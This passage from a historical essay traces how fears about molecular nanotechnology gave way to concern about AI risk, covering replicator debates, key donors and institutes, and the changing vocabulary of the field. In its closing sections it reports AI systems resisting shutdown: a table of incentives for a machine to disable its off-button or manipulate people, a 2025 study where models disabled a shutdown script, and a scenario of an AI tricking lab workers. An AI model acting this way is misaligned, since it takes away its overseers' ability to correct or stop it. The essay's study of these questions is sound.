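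Joy's model was the renunciation of biological weapons, which the United States had given up unconditionally before the 1972 treaty. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Nanotechnology also had a large potential commercial market, which biological weapons lacked. Joy accepted that inspectors would therefore need unprecedented access to private firms, and he wanted scientists to take an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

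The news that had changed Joy's mind also proved misleading. He expected molecular electronics to become "enormously lucrative within this decade", but chip makers kept shrinking silicon transistors instead.

Little in the essay was new to readers of Drexler, but Joy was a leading engineer with a general audience. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits Joy with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a halt to all nanotechnology research until researchers had dealt with the safety questions.

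Transhumanists were annoyed, and on 7 May the Extropy Institute's website carried *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which attacked Joy's "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking. This was unfair, because Joy had raised the ethics of nanotechnology at Foresight's own conference in 1989. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that development was inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

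### What the Foresight Guidelines ruled out

Some guidelines were nearly ready when Joy's essay appeared. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and others had met in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year earlier, to draft them. Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested using insurance to give developers a reason to comply.

The firmest rule in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". To ensure this, the guidelines suggest that a replicator might need a "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, wait for broadcast instructions, or stop working after a set date. They also discourage any design that could evolve, and call for encrypting each machine's blueprint so that a single copying error would scramble all of it and leave the machine unable to build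 anything. In a living cell, an error usually changes one part and leaves the rest working, so natural selection can act on the change.

Those rules deal with accidents. To stop people who wanted a weapon, the drafters relied on criminal law, legal liability and keeping the technology from anyone who refused to follow the rules. They endorsed no treaty because, they argued, a ban that worked on 99.99 per cent of developers would leave development to the other 0.01 per cent. But voluntary guidelines have the same problem, and it is probably worse.

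The Foresight Institute expected a longer wait for nanotechnology than Yudkowsky did. Its June 2000 press release, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, described full development as "still decades away".

### Freitas works out the heat

Drexler's calculation of how fast replicators could multiply had left out energy and heat. Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, added them within weeks of Joy's essay. He thanked Yudkowsky for comments on a draft of his analysis.

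*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) begins with a replicator more dangerous than Drexler's. It has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If food, distance and heat were no obstacle, the descendants of one replicator would consume all life on Earth, roughly 5 × 10^15 kilograms, in a little over two hours.

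Distance offers little protection. Replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres per second would need about a month to cover the planet from a single site, but an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to forty minutes.

Heat is a much better one. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building each kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. If the replicators ended up weighing as much as all living things do now, the total would be:

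5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 5 × 10^23 J

The Earth radiates more heat into space as it warms. In Freitas's simple model, a planet 4°C warmer than normal radiates about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the Sun. At that rate, shedding the heat from the replicators takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would warm the planet by more than 4°C.

| Average surface temperature | Time needed to shed the heat, about |
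|---|---|
| 8°C (the model without replicators) | No extra heat shed |
| 12°C | 20 months |
| 27°C | 4 months |
| 47°C | 7 weeks |
| 100°C | 2 weeks |

Above 100°C, the replicators would boil the biomass they fed on. They would also have to trade speed for stealth. A fast swarm would give off noticeable heat, and Freitas thought climate instruments could immediately detect a rise of about 4°C. A swarm slow enough to escape detection would need many years and would still have to consume plants faster than they grew back.

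The estimate of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas assumed that the replicators would be made mostly of carbon, but living things are only about 23 per cent carbon by weight. By his own reckoning, the replicators could therefore weigh no more than 23 per cent of what they had eaten. This reduces the heat in proportion and shortens the 20 months to between four and five. People would still have time to notice the attack, but much less time to invent a defence.

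The result also depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought that very efficient machines might waste only a thousandth as much energy, in which case the last round of copying could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close to that efficiency.

Freitas's most frightening case was airborne replicators he called grey dust, which would live on carbon dioxide and sunlight. Because they would not eat the biosphere, they could escape the limit set by the heat of digesting it. He estimated that the dust would block 1 per cent of sunlight, the least that current instruments could detect, after 1.85 days and reach full opacity about three and a half hours later. He nevertheless wrote that every case he examined seemed to permit early detection. For grey dust, this assumes far more sensitive dust monitors and a defence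 already in place. He imagined launching 88 kilograms of tiny machines with nets from each of a million sites, so the defenders would need mature nanotechnology before the attackers struck.

Freitas thought that such replicators were very unlikely to arise by accident, but he still called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, a small-scale form of relinquishment. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, told the Extropians' list that he had several concerns about the paper but was grateful for "hard numbers in a debate which has too often been about generalities".

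### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Heat would limit what replicators could do if somebody built them. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that nobody could build them.

Smalley began with the reason that Drexler's plan seemed to need replicators at all. A machine that placed a billion atoms per second would take about 19 million years to assemble 12 grams of carbon, so a useful factory would need enormous numbers of machines, and only machines could build that many. He then raised two objections to the machines themselves:

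- Fat fingers: a chemical reaction involves many atoms around the spot where a new bond forms. To control the reaction, Smalley argued, an assembler would have to hold each of them. Its fingers would also consist of atoms, so there would be no room for them all.
- Sticky fingers: an atom that bonds to a finger strongly enough for the machine to carry it may refuse to let go in the right place.

Smalley concluded that the job would require "magic fingers". The Foresight Institute said he wrote his article because he feared that Joy's warnings would endanger government funding for nanotechnology. That is an opponent's guess about his motives, and it doesn't affect whether his chemical argument is correct.

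Drexler challenged Richard Smalley in an open letter in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003). Drexler answered that he had never proposed an assembler with fingers that grip every atom. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without such fingers. An assembler would likewise hold a reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction.

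Smalley accepted that enzymes work, but noted that they do their chemistry in water. If assemblers worked the same way, they could make the sorts of things living cells make, but not steel or silicon chips. If they worked without water, he asked what chemistry would replace that of enzymes. Drexler replied that the ribosome was only a proof of principle. His factories would need no liquid because machinery would bring the molecules together instead of leaving them to drift until they met. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended, and that reliable control would still require something like an enzyme, surrounded by liquid. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of scaring children.

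Smalley's original objections were too broad. Ribosomes disprove any general claim that building molecules requires impossible "fingers". In 2003 a Japanese group used mechanical force from a microscope tip to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, which showed that a tip can sometimes release an atom. Smalley's later question was better, and Drexler answered it with calculations and designs but no working example. Building an assembler requires a set of reliable reactions that can make all of its parts, including the parts that carry out the reactions. Nobody knew whether such a set existed or how often its reactions would fail, and neither man offered an experiment to find out.

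The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side, arguing that nobody had managed to "sustain a scientific case" against him since his 1992 technical book. But critics don't usually have to prove a machine impossible to doubt it. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, objected that Smalley was denying the dangers of molecular assembly along with its promise. He predicted that by the 2020s it would be helping to end poverty and clean up the environment, but it has not done either so far.

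### The official reports

Governments and companies sided with Smalley. The blog post *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) offers the cynical explanation that his view was convenient, because if assemblers were impossible, nobody had to slow down commerce because of them. Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. Most of this money was for new materials, electronics and medicine. According to *The New Atlantis*, the politicians had believed they were paying for Drexler's version.

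In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that self-copying nanomachines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists in making them. They were more concerned about nanoparticles, which people might breathe in, and wanted regulators to treat them as new chemicals. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, called nanoparticle safety "low-hanging fruit" and said it was the one policy question in the American debate on which a broad consensus was forming.

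The American law also required a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join up without guidance. This is almost the opposite of what Drexler proposed, but the National Research Council's 2006 report considered his ideas too. Its reviewers did not call them impossible, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, or say which research would lead to them. They recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations. The report summarized the evidence fairly and gave no reason for urgency.

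### Drexler gives up the replicator

By then Drexler had withdrawn the most frightening part of his account, the free-living replicators. In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need them, and that small specialised machines fixed in place inside a factory, as on an assembly line, would be simpler and more efficient. The 2004 edition of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* adopted this view. A machine taken out of such a factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

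Grey goo would have to do much more than a factory does. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a list of five capabilities from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix had helped to found. Each tiny device would have to move about, protect itself from the weather, carry its full blueprint, digest whatever it found and build copies of itself, and nobody would combine all five by accident.

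The word "exponential" in the paper's title is still important, because advocates imagined a factory that could duplicate itself on command in about an hour. If every factory did so each hour, one would become almost 17 million in a day, as long as somebody kept supplying materials and power. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) therefore wrote that the main risk was what people would make, such as tiny security devices and large quantities of cheap, very strong conventional weapons. He also thought that determined terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, build true replicators. This was closer to what Drexler had mainly feared in 1986, deliberate misuse by governments, but an arms race in ordinary weapons was never likely to hold the public's attention as grey goo had.

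### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 Bostrom's institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom informally surveyed participants on how likely various disasters were before 2100. The table gives some of the median answers.

| Cause | At least a million dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% |
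| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 0.5% |

The respondents did give nanotechnology and AI the same 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, as is often quoted, but they thought nanotechnology was more likely to kill a million people. They also rated nanotechnology weapons ten times as dangerous as nanotechnology accidents, which suggests that specialists had already become much less worried about grey goo.

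The survey is a very poor measure of risk. The sample was small enough for Sandberg and Bostrom to plot every answer in an appendix. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably worry about them more than others do, and few of them can have been experts in both molecular machinery and AI. The organisers left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey is better evidence of what this community believed in 2008, two years after the National Research Council's report.

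Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) show how far opinion had moved. He gave unaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. He included nanotechnology among several lesser dangers, to which he gave a combined chance of one in fifty. These are one philosopher's judgements, so they are only loosely comparable with a group's medians.

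Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, reviewed atomically precise manufacturing in 2015. Its staff found little agreement on whether the technology was feasible or when, if ever, it might arrive. They also found very little work aimed directly at developing it. They took the possible dangers seriously, including new weapons and faster computers for AI, but did not make the technology one of their main causes.

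### Why the worry faded

Doubts about feasibility explain why most scientists and officials lost interest in molecular manufacturing, or never had any, but they don't explain the survey results. By 2008 Smalley had made his case and both official reports were out, yet Bostrom's circle still rated nanotechnology weapons as great a risk as AI. Something later must have led them to rate the two risks differently.

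The worry faded partly because progress was slow. People who expected assemblers by 2010 had to revise that date, and each year without much progress made the next forecast less alarming. But researchers had hardly tested Drexler's proposal, because the money went to other kinds of nanoscience. A well-funded failure would have been stronger evidence against it. Still, it is reasonable to worry less about assemblers when almost nobody is trying to build them.

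The progress of AI probably mattered most to the people in this history. From 2012, neural networks improved quickly at recognising images, then at playing games and writing, and companies spent more each year to improve them further. This gave worried people with limited time a clear reason to focus on AI. Success in AI attracted funding, so assemblers lacked funding partly because there was so little progress to show.

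The worry about molecular manufacturing also became part of the worry about AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had long expected a superintelligence to design molecular machines quickly. If AI is likely to come first, nanotechnology becomes a tool an AI might use, and there is no longer a need to list it as a separate risk.

### A weapon for a hostile AI

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in 2008, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In it, a superhuman AI with only an internet connection works out how to design proteins that fold into useful machines. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, then pays or tricks someone so that they mix the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude assembler that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker beside the beaker, and the AI uses it to build better ones. The scenario follows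 Drexler's path from proteins to assemblers, but takes about a week instead of decades.

The argument is an answer to the common question of how software without a body could hurt anyone. Its weakest part is the speed it assumes, because even a very fast mind has to wait for the results of experiments, as Max More pointed out in 1998. Supporters reply that a mind far better than ours would need fewer experiments. This is plausible, but nobody can say how many fewer.

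Freitas's grey dust also came back. Yudkowsky's widely read 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* described diamond-like "bacteria" that live on sunlight and air, spread round the world and kill everyone at once. He offered this as the minimum a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something better. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares still treat living cells as proof that much better molecular machines are possible. Doubts about assemblers do little to refute their conclusion, since an AI might use other means. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AIs kill most people with biological weapons.

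Fear of runaway replicators has also returned in biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, artificial cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. Nobody has made such a cell, and the scientists recommended that nobody try. Their recommendation applies Joy's idea of relinquishment to a single project, and this time the proposal came from specialists in the field.

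### The technology in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler, a molecular factory or an artificial replicator that can live in the wild. But protein design, which Drexler expected to be the first step, has gone well. The 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold.

The later steps have gone slowly. Chemists have made molecules that turn, walk or join a few amino acids in a chosen order, though far more slowly than a ribosome does. Zyvex Labs, a successor to Freitas's old employer, sells equipment that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with the tip of a microscope. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, holds patents by Freitas and Merkle on building structures by mechanically guided reactions. But these tools are large laboratory instruments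 that work on tiny areas, and none can copy itself.

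## How did the concern reach institutes, AI companies and donors?

From about 2005 a few rich people began to fund work on the dangers of AI, while almost nobody was funding research on assemblers. Much of the early money went to people who had met on transhumanist mailing lists. Within ten years their arguments had reached the founders of leading AI companies, largely through personal introductions, a series of conferences and one successful book.

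### An institute at Oxford

James Martin had made his fortune in information technology and planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom, by then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, heard about this from the philosopher Julian Savulescu and made his case to the university's development office. According to Ough, people at the institute tell of a dinner at which Bostrom won Martin over, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough for a few people for three years.

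Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, and Robin Hanson became a research associate. All three had argued about the singularity in the 1998 symposium. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the small staff felt they had to write papers other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant subjects, to pay the bills. By his figures, the institute received only about £4 million before 2016, some 60 per cent of it through the Oxford school that Martin had funded and the rest from the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors.

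In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at an Oxford conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind also spoke. The book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. In it Bostrom argued that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, a point he had made in 1998. He added that machines with very different goals would still pursue some of the same things, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with nearly any task. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

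Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth into a factory. Telling it to make exactly a million and then stop doesn't help, because there is always some chance that it miscounted. Recounting reduces that chance, so the machine would keep recounting and eventually turn the planet into counting equipment. Burden points out that the example assumes a machine that always maximises expected value, which people don't do, so general intelligence can't require it. This objection weakens any claim that disaster is inevitable more than it weakens the warning, since engineers train many AI systems to maximise a score.

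Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In December 2015 Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI. Most of the book's main ideas had circulated on mailing lists and blogs for years, but a business leader could recommend a book from Oxford University Press without having to explain the Extropian movement.

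Donations to FHI grew quickly after that, and it had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. From 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg, who was a member of FHI throughout, blames slow and rigid administration. Ough also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, who wrote that FHI's uncooperativeness constantly did it serious harm. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. By then its AI governance team had become an independent organisation. Ough credits two researchers who had spent time at FHI, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. Most large language models depend on this method.

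### From SL4 to LessWrong

Yudkowsky's SL4 list was for people already comfortable with the idea of a singularity, so it was a poor way to reach anyone else. A message of 6 June 2006 suggests how small this world was. Bill Hibbard, the reviewer who had wanted Kurzweil to take the threat from AI more seriously, complained on the list about a draft chapter in which Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, copied his answer to the lists of the World Transhumanist Association, the Extropians and researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.

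Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that builders wire a superintelligence to value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected, in a chapter first shared on four mailing lists, that such a machine might be satisfied by tiny artificial smiling faces. The chapter appeared two years later in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited, so list members could argue over it before most academics saw it.

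FHI started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for long stretches, and in 2009 his essays became the core of a new community site, LessWrong. Many of them explain probability, common errors in reasoning and how to change one's mind, and have little to do with AI. They attracted readers who would not have joined a transhumanist mailing list. Someone who began with the essays on overconfidence could be reading about superintelligence a few months later.

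One of these readers worked for GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (29 June 2010), he wrote that he knew about the risk from AI only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and talks with Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. He was interested in the community partly because so many of its members thought carefully about how to do as much good as possible. GiveWell later helped to create Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest donor.

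### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute needed supporters who were richer than most of its readers. In 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, put up $100,000 to match donations to the institute. That May the institute helped hold the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University, and the event became an annual conference.

More than 800 people attended the fourth summit, in New York in October 2009, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). A weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, Thiel, the philosopher David Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing. Discover magazine described a talk on self-driving electric cars and another by Gregory Benford on his company, which sold longevity supplements based on research with long-lived flies. Someone who came to hear Chalmers might well have left thinking that AI risk was just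 one of many hopes and fears about the future.

The summits spread the warning in a muddled way. They were better at bringing investors together with people who wanted to build AGI, and the most important of these meetings took place around the next summit.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a software engineer from New Zealand, read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in about 2001. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Both trends would make it more valuable to find learning methods that improve with scale. He expected engineers in the 2020s to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and thought this might lead to AGI.

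Legg was recalling a time more than twenty years earlier, but a 2011 blog post confirms that he held this view before the boom in neural networks. In it he left his forecast for human-level AI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his distribution. A skewed distribution of this type, starting in 2011, gives even odds by about 2027. Legg usually rounds this to 2028, and he repeated that date for a modest version of AGI in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He describes taking a forecast from Kurzweil, whose book discussed danger only briefly.

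According to TIME, Legg took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, contains a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the reward the machine can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that needs 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20. Nobody can calculate the full sum, since it covers infinitely many environments and no general method finds the shortest program.

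This formula ignores what the reward is for, which matters to anyone worried about AI. A machine scores highly by collecting any kind of reward, so one that is brilliant at making park benches could get the same score as one that is brilliant at medicine. According to TEDAI's speaker biography, *Shane Legg*, the definition won Legg a research prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute.

In 2009, a year after objecting in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg proposed an alternative to the Singularity Institute's approach on his blog, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes. As he understood it, the Institute trusted only a single coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organisation to back several promising teams, drop those that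 stalled and develop ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would move to making its design as safe as possible.

Legg's plan relies on people recognising serious progress in time, and on the successful team being willing to slow down when it has the most to gain from continuing. One reader compared the plan to the argument for making viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

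On 31 October 2009, Legg spoke to about 50 people at a meeting of British transhumanists in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then try to build brain-like AGI. The most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, so a program slightly below human level might suddenly far exceed it. Legg also expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

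The slide was largely accurate. The first supercomputers to pass 10^18 operations a second arrived in about 2022. By then, deep networks had transformed AI, and there was no accepted theory of how to make a superintelligence safe. The sudden jump did not happen, partly because companies trained their best models on enormous computers from the beginning.

Legg was then at University College London, where he met Hassabis in 2009. The next summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August 2010 (*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, 2010). Legg gave a talk there on a practical test, based on his definition, that scored programs on more than a thousand simple environments. He and Hassabis were also looking for money.

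Two published histories describe what happened, but both are cited here at second hand. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. They misdate both the founding of FHI and *Superintelligence*, but their source for this episode is a book by the journalist Cade Metz. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as summarised in *Book Review*, adds that Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. The accounts are consistent with each other and with the dates, but they probably depend on the memories of the same few people, and Legg does not tell the story in his podcast interview.

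Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London that year, and Thiel's first investment was reportedly about £1.4 million. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

DeepMind's funding is the clearest case in which the transhumanist network affected how AI itself developed. Few investors in 2010 would have backed a company that said it wanted to build AGI, and Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding even though he had concluded that such projects could kill everyone. The founders might have found another backer. Legg, who as a co-founder is not a neutral judge, says that DeepMind perhaps sped AI up a bit but that much of the work would have happened before long anyway.

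Safety research at DeepMind began slowly. Legg recalls that the company made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man agreed to work on safety only part-time because he feared for his career. He had already published on the subject and was convinced of the danger, but he thought it risky to be known only for safety work.

### The larger donors

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays and met him in 2009. He gave money to the Singularity Institute, invested in DeepMind and in 2012 helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In January 2015 Musk, who had recently read Bostrom, pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had also co-founded, distributed the money, and researchers at FHI received $1.8 million from its first round of grants.

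The largest sums came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Toby Ord, who also worked at FHI, helped start it in 2009 while working on global poverty. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong in 2012 and advised against donating to it. He changed his mind about the importance of AI risk over the next few years, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

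| Year | Source | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | James Martin | Oxford University, with a small part for FHI | Over £70 million |
| 2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000 in matching funds |
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
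| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |
| 2021 | Investors led by Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | $124 million |

The last entry is an investment, so Tallinn could expect to profit from it. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic to build advanced AI more safely, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had known Legg since about 2005. By 2021 people who feared AI were funding both research on its dangers and companies that built it. They hoped that careful builders would set an example. But another well-funded company could push its competitors to hurry, and donors who owned shares in it could hardly judge that risk impartially.

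Depending on so few people caused problems. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began planning huge donations to benefit the long-term future, and staff from FHI and nearby organisations travelled to the Bahamas to help. His business collapsed that autumn, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Open Philanthropy remained the main funder and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

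### How the language changed

In 2010 Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, began *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) by explaining that the Singularity Institute was not affiliated with Singularity University. Kurzweil had founded the university and advised the institute, and Goertzel advised both. If the institute's own advisers had to clear this up for AI researchers, the name was a handicap. The institute sold the name and the summits to the university, and announced at the end of January 2013 that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Burden dates the change to 2012, when the institute was already preparing it.)

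Some members had been arguing for a different way to persuade researchers. The LessWrong post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* groups people by how much it would take to convince them. Blog posts had already convinced the easiest, while some researchers would take years of friendship. Between them was a large group who might be persuaded by good papers on safety in computer science journals, written by many different authors. Those papers did not exist, and the institute had neither the staff nor the money to write them.

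Progress in neural networks after 2012 gave such authors something to study. FHI members began to publish at AI conferences, partly, according to Sandberg, to answer sceptics who doubted that there was any science to do. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers discussed a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or earn its reward for a clean room by covering a mess so that it can't see it. They left out the singularity and immortality, and although they cited Bostrom, they argued that people could discuss accidents productively without his extreme scenarios, which tended to make the discussion less precise.

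The term "Friendly AI" gave way to "AI safety", and then to "alignment" for the part of the work concerned with an AI's goals. "Friendly" had made people think of a robot companion. "Safety" sounded like ordinary engineering, as with bridges or aircraft, and "alignment" suggested a system that does what somebody intends. Nanotechnology was still discussed, but mainly as something a superintelligence might use. By about 2010, FHI had wound down most of its research on human enhancement because its staff thought AI would matter more.

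This was partly salesmanship and partly a real change of mind. An engineer can want a robot to avoid breaking vases without believing in uploading, so thousands of people could now work on the problem. But the change also made it easier to forget why the founders had cared. A company can train its robots not to break vases and still not know whether a much more capable system would let anyone correct it.

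The new wording also moved the question of which ethics an AI should follow out of the field. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. He did not say how much agreement would be enough. Legg, by contrast, said in his podcast interview that choosing the ethics is "not a technical problem" and belongs to society. Leaving the choice to society is more democratic than leaving it to programmers, but society has no settled way to decide either.

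### One argument from 2001 to 2025

The worry that a machine might resist correction has persisted through every change of vocabulary. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked about the character of a whole mind, and whether its actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". He proposed a machine that treats its goals as a best guess and therefore welcomes correction.

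After Yudkowsky changed his mind, he asked for something closer to a proof. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote on SL4 that assurance would require an accurate model of the AI that puts essentially all the probability on good outcomes, provided the chips worked as described.

By 2015 the question concerned a machine's shutdown button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, who included Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Burden summarises the difficulty they found. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine's expected score is 10 points if it carries on with its work, and that its designers also give it a fixed number of points for being shut down.

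| Points for shutdown | What the machine gains by doing |
|---|---|
| 5 | Disabling the button, because shutdown would cost it 5 points |
| 15 | Frightening people into pressing the button, which earns 5 extra points |
| 10 | Taking a wild gamble and forcing a shutdown if it fails |

In the last and least obvious case, the machine is made indifferent to shutdown on average, so being shut down is worth 10 points, the same as steady work. A gamble with an even chance of 20 points or nothing is also worth 10. But if the machine can get itself shut down whenever it loses, the gamble is worth (20 + 10) / 2 = 15, so the machine prefers it to steady work. This result depends on a machine that calculates in this way, and cleverer scoring rules might avoid it, but it shows that the problem doesn't require malice or a will to live.

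Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, tested whether working models would resist being shut down. They gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the script, even when the instructions told them not to interfere, and in some versions of the test a model did so in up to 97 per cent of runs. The researchers could count failures, change a sentence in the instructions and count again, which nobody could do in 2001.

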